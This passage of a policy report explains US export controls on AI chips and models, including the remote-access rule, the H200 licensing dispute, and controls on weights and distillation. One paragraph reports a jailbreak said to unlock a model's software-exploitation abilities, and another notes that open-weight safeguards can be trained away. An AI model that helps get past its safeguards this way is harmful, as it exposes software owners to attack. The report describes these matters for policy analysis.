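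TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so the rules would achieve little if they covered only goods shipped from the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad needs a US licence in the same way as an American one if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the factory that made it depends on equipment that is itself such a product. Almost all chip designers use American software, and every leading factory uses some American machines, so hardly any advanced chip falls outside the rule. A Taiwanese factory can need a US licence to ship a chip to China even if no American company designed, made or sold the chip.

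The 2022 rule also covers some exports out of China. If a Chinese company uses American software to design an advanced AI chip, it needs a US licence to send the production design to a factory in another country. BIS justified this by saying that other chips from Chinese designers had ended up supporting China's military.

A factory cannot always tell who is behind a design, however. In 2024, analysts who took apart a Huawei AI chip found a die made by TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued the following January, requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs to the most powerful group unless they have good evidence otherwise. They can rely, for example, on BIS's approval of the designer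 or on a trusted packager's confirmation that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). In November 2026, BIS removed some of these options for designers from countries that need a licence for AI chips.

### Who owns the buyer

Under the 2022 rule, a Chinese company could open a subsidiary in Germany, buy H100s there and use them to train models for the parent company. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) gives this as the reason for the headquarters test, which took effect on 17 November 2023. A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

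In January 2025, just before Trump took office, the Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork with a single global system. The AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few restrictions. China and the other embargoed countries remained cut off. Every other country could import only a limited amount unless its companies or government made special arrangements with Washington. The basic allowance was 790 million TPP per country over three years, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced models for the first time.

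The middle tier included India, Israel, Switzerland and even some members of the European Union, such as Poland. Morrison Foerster recounts that industry and foreign partners protested. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The bureau said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The decision also suited officials who, like Sacks, favour wide chip sales. The rule's main attraction had been its limit on how many chips could accumulate in any country from which they might be diverted to China. Without it, BIS had to deal with such countries one at a time.

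When the rule was abandoned, exporters were unsure whether the headquarters test for the most powerful chips had lapsed too, because the rule had moved that test into its new worldwide system. A year later, on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that sellers still needed a licence to supply these chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere outside the United States.

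The move made the test stricter. In 2023, a seller broke the rule only if it knew the chips were going to such a company. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), liability for the most powerful chips is now strict, so a seller can break the rule without knowing who the buyer's parent is. Until further notice, BIS is letting data centres keep using chips they had already received.

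These rules did not stop a German company from buying H100s for itself and renting them to a Chinese company, because the buyer was German and the chips stayed in Germany.

### What the buyer will do with it

BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. A foreign customer could run programs on a remote machine without receiving any controlled goods, software or technology, so no licence was needed.

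The interim final rule of 19 November 2026 leaves much of that position in place. It attaches the licence requirement to the chips instead, based on what the data centre will do with them. If the German company now wants to buy H100s, the seller has to work through these questions:

1. Will the data centre supply computing power, directly or through intermediaries, to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country? If not, the new rule on remote access does not apply.
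2. Will the power available to such companies exceed 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the combined TPP of the chips? The seller must count linked data centres together.
3. Will the customers use it only for commercial recommender systems? If so, the seller needs no licence under this rule.
4. If the sale is still within the rule, the seller applies for a licence.

The rule applies if the seller has "knowledge" of the intended use. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by deliberately not asking.

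The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, or only 333 B200s, which would fill fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Leading developers use far more. The hypothetical trillion-weight model that needs 100,000 H100s for five weeks would take over 12 years on 760. But DeepSeek reported that V3 took 2.8 million hours of H800 time, or about two months on its 2,048 chips. On 760 chips, the same training would have taken five months. A company that rented just under the limit could therefore build a model like V3, which was among the best open-weight models at its release in December 2024, but it could not keep up with today's leaders.

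A Chinese company might try to rent 700 H100s in each of ten data centres. The rule counts linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one whole. Ten sites training a single model would have to exchange results constantly, so they would probably count as linked. Sites running a finished model would have little need for a shared network, because each could hold its own copy and answer its own users. Splitting up the chips may therefore work better for running models than for training them, though BIS says it is worried about both.

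The exemption for recommender systems is also difficult to enforce. Shopping sites and video apps need a great deal of computing power to choose what each user sees, and the chips that do this can also train a language model. A data centre that rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese video company has to find out what the company runs on them. BIS requires robust checks on customers, but an operator that can measure how heavily its chips are used may be unable to tell what they are being used for.

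The rule still applies if a customer's use of the chips changes after the sale. A data centre that bought its chips to serve German customers needs a licence before it starts supplying Chinese customers above the threshold. Morrison Foerster says this holds even if the present owner had no part in the original sale, for instance if it bought the chips second-hand. The rule also covers chips built into a foreign-made server. Export law often exempts foreign goods that contain small amounts of American content, but BIS has ruled out that exemption here.

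Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that don't "face future export restrictions", which would presumably make it hard to buy more chips. That could hurt them more than a fine, because they have to replace their hardware every few years.

The rule's separate licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries applies even if no Chinese customer is involved. Its exemption for American-owned buyers depends on monthly reports to BIS. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, lists possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including restrictions on their own exports to the United States. This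 five-country requirement is much narrower than the worldwide system that Trump's officials abandoned, but they could move some way back towards that system by extending the list.

Here is how the rules apply to several possible sales of H100s, all since 19 November 2026:

| Buyer and use | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company in Shanghai | Yes | Destination |
| Its subsidiary in Germany | Yes | Ownership |
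| A Malaysian company with only Malaysian customers | Yes | Destination |
| An American company's data centre in Malaysia, with the same customers | No, but BIS must receive reports | American ownership |
| A German company renting 1,000 to a Chinese chatbot developer | Yes | Use |
| A German company renting 500 to the same developer | No | Below the threshold |
| A German company renting 1,000 to a Chinese shopping site for recommendations | No | Exempt use |

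Chips that stay in the United States appear to be outside the rule, because nobody exports them. A Chinese company that rented computing power in Texas would then face fewer restrictions than one that rented it in Germany. BIS may care less because American authorities can investigate a data centre in Texas much more easily, but the computing power would be just as useful to the company.

In these examples, an American developer could rent 100,000 chips from the German company without a licence and train whatever it liked. BIS worries about what Chinese customers might train, but it decides who needs a licence by where the customer is headquartered and does not test the models. The rule therefore does nothing about the danger that a well-meaning American company might lose control of its own system. But it does weaken the argument that governments cannot regulate AI because the technology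 is too hard to measure. BIS has set a numerical threshold for computing power, changed the measure when companies designed around it, and told data centres to find out what their customers are doing. California and the EU already use computing power to decide which of their developers have extra duties. They also have to decide what those duties should be, which is harder than deciding whom to keep out.

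The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan that they had never seen this happen before. The arrangement suggests that the White House wanted tighter control over chip exports than BIS had provided.

### Machines and memory

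Controls on finished chips limit how much computing power Chinese companies can buy now. Controls on chip-making machines work more slowly, by limiting how many advanced chips China can make for itself in later years. One machine can process wafers for a decade or more, so a factory loses many years of production for each machine it can't get. A machine delivered before the controls began can also undermine them for years.

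For chipmaking machines, BIS looks mainly at what a factory can make. The 2022 rule covers factories in China that produce any of three kinds of advanced chips: logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, dense working memory, and storage chips with at least 128 layers. Such chips go into phones and missiles as well as AI servers. The controls can apply to a Chinese phone-chip factory with no AI customers because its machines could later make AI chips.

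The 2022 rule also limits what people can do, because chipmaking machines need expert maintenance. Americans need a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if they don't know what the chips are for. BIS argued that the final use is hard to discover because China deliberately mixes civilian and military industry. For factories in China run by companies from allied countries, the bureau chose to review applications case by case instead of presuming denial.

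High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a component that China needs to make competitive AI chips. BIS began controlling HBM in December 2024, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* notes, and used the foreign direct product rule to apply the controls to Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. The bureau also announced 140 additions to its Entity List, the list of organisations that need a licence for American goods, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). A company like Huawei may get enough logic dies made in China but be unable to use them for lack of memory. The November 2026 rule on data centres does not cover HBM. Memory does no arithmetic by itself, so it would add nothing to a data centre's TPP.

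The controls on chips and on chipmaking machines depend on each other. When Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they have more reason to buy Huawei's, and Huawei can use the money to improve its designs and build up its suppliers. The US government is counting on the shortage of machines and memory to keep Huawei from meeting that demand. If the shortage eases, the ban on selling American chips will have given Huawei a large home market without its strongest competitor.

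## The dispute over selling chips to a rival

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, wants Chinese companies to keep buying from Nvidia so that they do not turn to Huawei, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to keep advanced American chips away from those companies. Both men say they are defending the national interest against China. The US government has reversed its policy several times since April 2025, and each reversal offers some evidence about who is right.

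### The case for selling

A chip costs the same to design however many countries it is sold in, so sales in each extra country help pay for the next design. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has put the Chinese market for data-centre chips at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's results.

In July 2025 Lutnick said the aim of selling chips to China was to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack" without selling them the best chips. The stack includes software as well as chips. Most AI programmers use Nvidia's CUDA tools, and code written for them needs reworking before it runs on a Huawei chip, so switching is expensive for a company with years of such code. Croucher (2026) explains in *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"* that once Chinese companies depend on the stack, Washington could pressure Beijing by threatening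 to stop the supply.

Huang adds that the sales Nvidia loses fund a competitor. In May 2025 he called the controls "a failure" and said they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from almost 95% to 50%. Huawei could also compete for Nvidia's customers in other countries once its chips are good enough.

The argument about research money is weak now. Nvidia assumed no data-centre chip sales to China in its forecast for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Its revenue that quarter still doubled from a year earlier, to $115.8 billion, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The amount returned to shareholders was more than three times Nvidia's total operating expenses, including research, in the previous quarter. The argument might apply better to a smaller chip designer, or to Nvidia if demand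 elsewhere collapsed.

Two of Huang's other claims are hard to reconcile. In an April 2026 podcast, he said that China has abundant energy and can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. If so, withholding Nvidia's chips does China little harm, and threatening to withhold them later would also have little effect.

### The case for withholding

Opponents of the sales begin their argument with China's shortage of computing power. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, points out that Chinese AI companies call this shortage their main bottleneck. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates that Chinese factories would produce the equivalent of 390,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026. The estimate averages two forecasts, one of which includes about twice as many Huawei chips as the other.

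The shortage matters for Huang's point about Huawei. Selling Nvidia chips to China would leave it with less computing power only if each chip sold reduced Huawei's output, now or later, by more than one equivalent chip. In the short run the reduction is probably close to zero, because a lack of high-bandwidth memory limits what Huawei can make and it can sell all of that anyway. Over a longer period, lost revenue could slow Huawei's investment. But if Nvidia sold 890,000 H200s, canceling out China's gain would require Huawei to make 890,000 fewer equivalent chips in later years, more than two years of Chinese production at the 2026 rate. This does not refute Lutnick, who may accept a stronger Chinese AI industry if it runs on American hardware.

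The chips could also help China's armed forces. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied organisations that had won more than one AI contract from the Chinese military, and CNAS cites its finding that nearly three-quarters were civilian companies that reported no state ownership. An exporter that checks only whether its customer is a military body would therefore miss most of these contractors. American companies also work for their own military, and CNAS counts up to $800 million in Pentagon contracts with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

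If Beijing plans to replace American chips as soon as it can, China's dependence on them will give Washington no lasting influence, and sales will help Chinese developers in the meantime. Croucher points out that supporters of controls do not have to prove that controls will stop China for good, only that they will delay China and raise its costs.

### The H20: stopped, then allowed

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip the company had designed to fall just below the 2023 limits. According to a filing by Nvidia (2025), officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the company took a $5.5 billion charge and that AMD's MI308 fell under the same restriction.

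The administration changed its mind in July. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. TrendForce, which follows the chip industry, reported in November that Nvidia had received licences. But the big orders never came, and VectorShift puts H20 sales for that quarter at only about $50 million, which it blames on politics and stronger Chinese competitors.

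Supporters of sales can argue that the halt gave Chinese buyers a good reason to look elsewhere, because it showed that Washington could cut them off overnight. Opponents can reply that Beijing was never going to let the dependence last, since Chinese regulators told companies to stop ordering the chip after Lutnick's remark about addiction. Both explanations could be true. Either way, stopping and restarting sales is a poor way to keep Chinese buyers dependent, and a three-month ban does little to hold China back.

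### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed but has faster memory, and its total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times the H20's. The decision left out Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation, and its successor Rubin (Fortune, 2025). According to a source quoted in ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*, officials thought selling no chips would help Huawei, and they saw the H200 as a compromise between that and selling Blackwell chips.

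The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Sellers still need a licence for the H200. The change is that officials now review applications case by case, where before they presumed denial, if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The seller also has to meet these conditions:

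- **Volume.** China and Macau may receive no more than 50% of the computing power that American customers have bought in the form of that same chip since its launch.
- **Supply.** The sale must not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
- **Users.** The buyer must not be a military, intelligence or weapons organisation, and must keep such organisations from using the chips remotely. It must also screen its customers, and the seller has to give BIS a list of expected remote users from China and seven other countries.
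- **Models.** If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers may pass on model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory in the United States must check a sample from every shipment.

Taken literally, the condition on models would prevent a Chinese developer that rents these chips from publishing an open-weight model, since anyone could download it. The US government places no such limit on American developers.

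Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide, says that only chips already on the American market qualify, so Nvidia cannot design another chip just for China and sell it under this policy. The guide also says that the policy does not cover Chinese companies' sites abroad. BIS will consider applications to sell H200s to a company in Shanghai, but it still presumes denial if the same company wants them for a data centre in Singapore.

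### How the 25% charge works

Trump had said that the United States would receive 25% of the sales. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the money when the chips enter the country. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and BIS still presumes it will deny licenses to ship them directly from there to China, so Nvidia has to bring them to the United States for testing first. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, this import triggers the duty.

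The legal basis is Trump's proclamation of 14 January, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs and several other domestic uses, so the duty falls mainly on chips that are going abroad. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, but the proclamation rules that out. Its stated purpose is to reduce the country's dependence on foreign factories, because the United States fully makes only about 10% of the chips it needs. Yet it exempts most of the chips that stay in the country and so add to that dependence.

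The duty applies only within two narrow ranges of performance, which fit the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The table shows how the rule and the duty treat five chips, using the manufacturers' specifications:

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Case-by-case review? | 25% duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | about 4,000 | No, made only for China | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
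| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No | No |

The charge works against Lutnick's aim. If Nvidia passes it on to buyers, Huawei's chips become relatively cheaper, and if Nvidia absorbs it, it has less revenue left for research. The charge also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales.

### Do the conditions meet the objections?

CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s and that AMD had sold MI325Xs equivalent to another 97,000. If American customers bought 85% of both, the volume cap would allow exports to China of half that amount, the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. That would be more than twice China's own expected production for 2026 and nearly as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If BIS also approved older chips such as the H100, which are not subject to the duty, the total could reach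 2.3 million.

The November rule on remote access requires a licence once a foreign data centre supplies Chinese customers with computing power equal to about 760 such chips. The January cap is more than 1,100 times as high. The two figures serve different purposes, since the cap limits national sales and the November threshold determines when a single data centre has to apply. But they also come from officials with different aims.

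The condition on supply could block almost every sale if officials enforced it strictly. TSMC makes the H200 with the same process and advanced packaging as Blackwell chips, and CNAS quotes TSMC's chief executive saying that such capacity was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix had sold all its high-bandwidth memory through 2026. Making an H200 therefore very likely uses a factory slot that an American customer wanted. As CNAS concludes, the rule describes what the administration currently wants and does little to restrain it, because officials decide how strictly to read each condition and can change the rule at any time.

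The checks on users are also weak. A Chinese cloud company would have to tell Washington which of its customers have military links, although Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's security services. BIS can punish the American seller, but it has little power over the Chinese buyer once the chips arrive.

These weaknesses have mattered little so far because few chips have been shipped to China. Nvidia told investors that Beijing had restricted purchases of H200s that Washington had approved. Croucher reports that H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in July 2026. According to Secwatch.observer, the company again assumes no such sales to China in the current quarter.

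Beijing's restrictions weaken the theory of dependence, which requires a willing buyer. They don't fully support the case for withholding either, since a government desperate for computing power would presumably have taken the chips. Beijing may value Huawei's growth more than a quick gain, or Chinese developers may be getting enough computing power by renting and smuggling. Beijing can also wait and lift its restrictions if it needs H200s later. Companies could then apply for up to 890,000 of them, unless Washington has changed the rule.

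### What happened to American satellites

People who say that controls strengthen foreign competitors often cite the case of commercial satellites. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed shortly after launch. Two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, helped investigate Chinese launch failures, and members of Congress feared that their advice had also improved China's missiles. Congress then classified commercial satellites as weapons. From March 1999, American companies needed an arms licence from the State Department to export one, even to a close ally.

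The American share of commercial satellite-making fell from 83% before the change to 50% after it, according to figures from The Space Review, an online space publication, that The Economist quoted in 2008. European manufacturers saw an opening, and Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, built satellites without any American parts that needed a licence. A Chinese rocket launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, in 2007.

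There is disagreement about how much of the decline the licences caused. The telecoms crash of the early 2000s cut orders sharply just after the rule took effect. European companies had been merging and improving for years, and a weak euro made their products cheaper until about 2002. The market was also tiny. In a year with 20 orders, each one moves a country's share by five percentage points. Still, American manufacturers complained of long waits for licences, and their competitors advertised satellites that avoided American rules, so the licences very probably explain some of the loss.

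This history gives only limited support to the case for selling chips to China. Satellite buyers could turn at once to European companies that already made comparable products, while Huawei cannot yet meet Chinese demand for chips. The satellite rules also hindered sales to allies, which brought in most of the money. In that respect they resemble the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, or the new licences for Malaysia and Singapore, more than a ban on sales to China. Congress later let the government return most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's lighter rules, which happened in 2014, but kept the ban on exporting them to China.

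The satellite comparison does hold for the removal of American parts. European manufacturers took several years to design them out because they no longer trusted the supply. Chinese chipmakers have had a stronger reason to do the same since 2022.

### The split in the autumn of 2026

The argument inside the administration became public in November, during a scandal over Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. The Singapore company had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and American officials suspected it of passing some on to China, which the company denies. The Treasury, the State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export blacklist. Bessent said so on television and noted that the Commerce Department had not acted: "Commerce has the pen." Catalini and Rugaber, in *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP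 CABINET SPLIT*, called his remarks an unusually public rebuke of a fellow Cabinet member.

Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, drew on six unnamed officials and others with knowledge of the discussions. According to them, Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and each time Lutnick's Commerce Department failed to carry it out. At the 5 November meeting, Lutnick warned that the measures would start a trade war with China. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick there but did not immediately comment on the rest.

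Ten days later BIS released its rule on remote access, which the Treasury and the National Security Council had written for it. *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, as saying that Commerce seemed to have been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line".

The next morning, as he left for talks in Asia, Trump declined to take a side. He described one view as not wanting to insult China and the other as doing "what you have to do", and said that neither was wrong or right. He left Huawei, research money and dependence on American software out of both descriptions. Trump also weighs chip controls against trade and his relationship with Xi, and a president can believe that "whoever wins AI wins" and still soften a control to protect a trade deal. This helps to explain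 why his approval did not settle the matter.

### Congress steps in

Members of Congress have pressed Lutnick to explain why his department did not act sooner. They also questioned Huang, who had resigned in November and returned to his post less than two weeks later. House members interviewed him in private for more than 11 hours, and on 3 December he testified to the Senate Banking Committee.

Huang told the senators he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, but maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules and had not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). As a remedy, he offered Fleet Intelligence, a system that helps locate the company's chips. His admission weakens the case for selling in one respect, because smuggling gives China computing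 power while Washington has no control over the supply. Huang's supporters can answer that if the chips get through anyway, America may as well sell them openly.

Senator Warren asked whether Nvidia, in its licence applications, had played down the risk of military use. Huang defended the company's argument that China's armed forces were unlikely to rely on American technology. That may be true of weapons that have to work in a war, when supplies and support could stop. The argument is less convincing for training a model, since the military could keep using the trained model even if it later lost the chips.

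The two parties are close on this subject. According to Hendrix's transcript, Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said that anyone looking for bipartisanship in a broken political environment had found it. He said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut".

Congress has had more trouble turning this agreement into law. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers first, but Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. BIS put a weaker version of the idea into its January rule. In the same month, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to rented computing power, and its Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require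 chips to report their location. Morgan Lewis also lists the Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act, H.R. 6996, among the proposals that could ease or tighten the controls. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The November rule already does much of what supporters of the Remote Access Security Act wanted. But BIS can abandon a rule, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule. A statute would leave Lutnick and Trump much less room to change course during trade talks with China.

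## Why models are harder to control than chips

The chip rules that Lutnick and Congress are arguing over all apply to goods that a company has to manufacture, pack and ship. US officials care about chips mainly because people train and run AI models on them. They have also tried twice to control the models themselves, but they never enforced the first attempt and withdrew the second after 18 days.

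Models are hard to control mainly because they are files. At one byte per weight, the hypothetical trillion-weight model takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive the size of a playing card. Someone could send it abroad over a one-gigabit-per-second office connection in a little over two hours. The copy would work as well as the original, which the owner would still have. Nobody can copy an H100 this way, so a buyer who wants another one has to wait while TSMC and a memory maker repeat months of work.

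Chips are also easier to detect than model weights. A customs officer can open a crate of servers and read the serial numbers, and a data centre with 100,000 chips is a large building that uses a lot of power. Weights sent over an encrypted connection look like any other traffic. Chip supply is also more concentrated. TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips, so a government can restrict most of the supply through one company. Three American companies build the best models, but others are close enough behind that a customer they refuse may just use another developer's model. New developers can also appear quickly, as DeepSeek did in 2023.

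A seller can't take back chips or weights after delivery. But chips break down and fall behind newer ones, so the buyer has to return for more, while weights never wear out and run faster on each new generation of hardware. A developer that keeps the weights and only lets customers use the model over a network has more control than a chip seller, because it can cut a customer off within minutes.

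A model's abilities can leave a country in three ways. Someone can send the weights abroad or steal them. A customer abroad can use the model while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Another developer can also train its own model on the original model's answers, a method called distillation. A rule that blocks one of these routes may not block the others.

### The control on weights

The Biden administration tried to control model weights in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS created an entry on the US control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure that California's law now uses. Training DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a twenty-fifth of the threshold.

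As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain, companies from the United States and certain allied countries could still send such weights anywhere except to countries under arms embargo, though BIS planned strict security conditions for storing them abroad. The control also covered some weights trained in other countries on chips made with American technology. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* warned cloud companies about foreign-owned customers who wanted help training a model that fell under 4E091, because handing over the finished weights would have been an export.

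BIS exempted open-weight models of any size, and closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, because a licence cannot protect a model that anyone can download, or a model weaker than one anyone can download. An American developer could therefore have published its weights for anyone to download, including companies in Shanghai, without the licence it would have needed to sell them to one of those companies. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could also have loosened the control by releasing a stronger open-weight model, since any American closed models it overtook would have become exempt.

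Nobody found out how the control on weights would work in practice. In May 2025 Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials to ignore the whole Diffusion Rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The control on weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule removed the 4E091 entry, as Morrison Foerster note. Most of the objections to the Diffusion Rule had been to its limits on chips, so its fate is poor evidence that a control on weights cannot work.

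A licence requirement would not have stopped model theft, because thieves would have ignored it. Only the developer's own security can prevent theft.

### Cutting off foreign users

Developers already restrict who may use their models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic serves customers in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies elsewhere whose majority owners are based in China. This is a private version of the headquarters test that BIS applies to chip buyers.

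The US government went much further on 12 June 2026, when Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

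Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. An American company had told them that researchers could get unrestricted access to the models' hacking abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in software and writing code to exploit them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It also argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, but outsiders cannot judge the dispute because the government did not publish its letter or its evidence.

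The government then retreated in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reports that around the same time OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model. On 30 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both of Anthropic's models. According to DW, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, deal with them early and cooperate with the government.

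The order's legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, or the use of a model as an export. Treating use as an export contradicts BIS's long-standing opinions on remote access. Congress would hardly need the Remote Access Security Act to grant this power if the department already had it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

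An administration that opposes binding limits on leading American developers imposed a severe one for 18 days. It used a law about foreigners, but Americans lost the models too. Export law made this easy because the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence, without a vote or a published reason. Anthropic objected that the order lacked the fair and transparent process that a statute should provide. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that without broader safety regulation, the department may have no tool except such one-off private orders. On that view, resistance to a general law has left developers still subject to government control and made that control harder to predict.

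The voluntary framework the administration agreed with developers in August may have made some of this permanent. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system for models. Because the framework's text is private, outsiders cannot tell whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Allies have reason to care, since Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

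Open-weight models are the largest gap in any control on access. Their developers cannot monitor how people use them, cut off an attacker or withdraw a dangerous version, and users can train away the safeguards. If the best open-weight models stay six or seven months behind closed models at cybersecurity, then by around the end of the year anyone will be able to download hacking skills like those Washington restricted in June. Restricting access to closed models still gives defenders time to fix their software, but they have to use it quickly.

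### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation needs neither the weights nor the developer's consent. Engineers send questions to a strong "teacher" model, throw out the bad answers, and train a "student" model to produce the good ones. Customers who use the teacher over a network usually get only the finished text. Someone who holds its weights can also see the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next word, and training on those probabilities teaches the student more.

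*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), which reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, includes a typical case. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then used these examples to further train Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights.

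This kind of training takes very little computation. If each example ran to 2,000 tokens (fragments of text), one pass through all of them required about as much computation as a single H100 does in six or seven hours. But Alibaba had already trained the model on about 18 trillion tokens, more than 800,000 times as much text. Training on the o1 answers could teach the model to lay out a long solution, but most of its knowledge and most of its ability to understand the question came from the earlier training.

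Distillation works best for passing selected skills to a model that is already good. It cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and a developer still needs advanced chips. But it can save a lot of computing power, because the teacher model has to solve a hard problem only once. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. The student model can also be much smaller than the teacher, and so cheaper to run, which suits Beijing's plan to put AI into factories.

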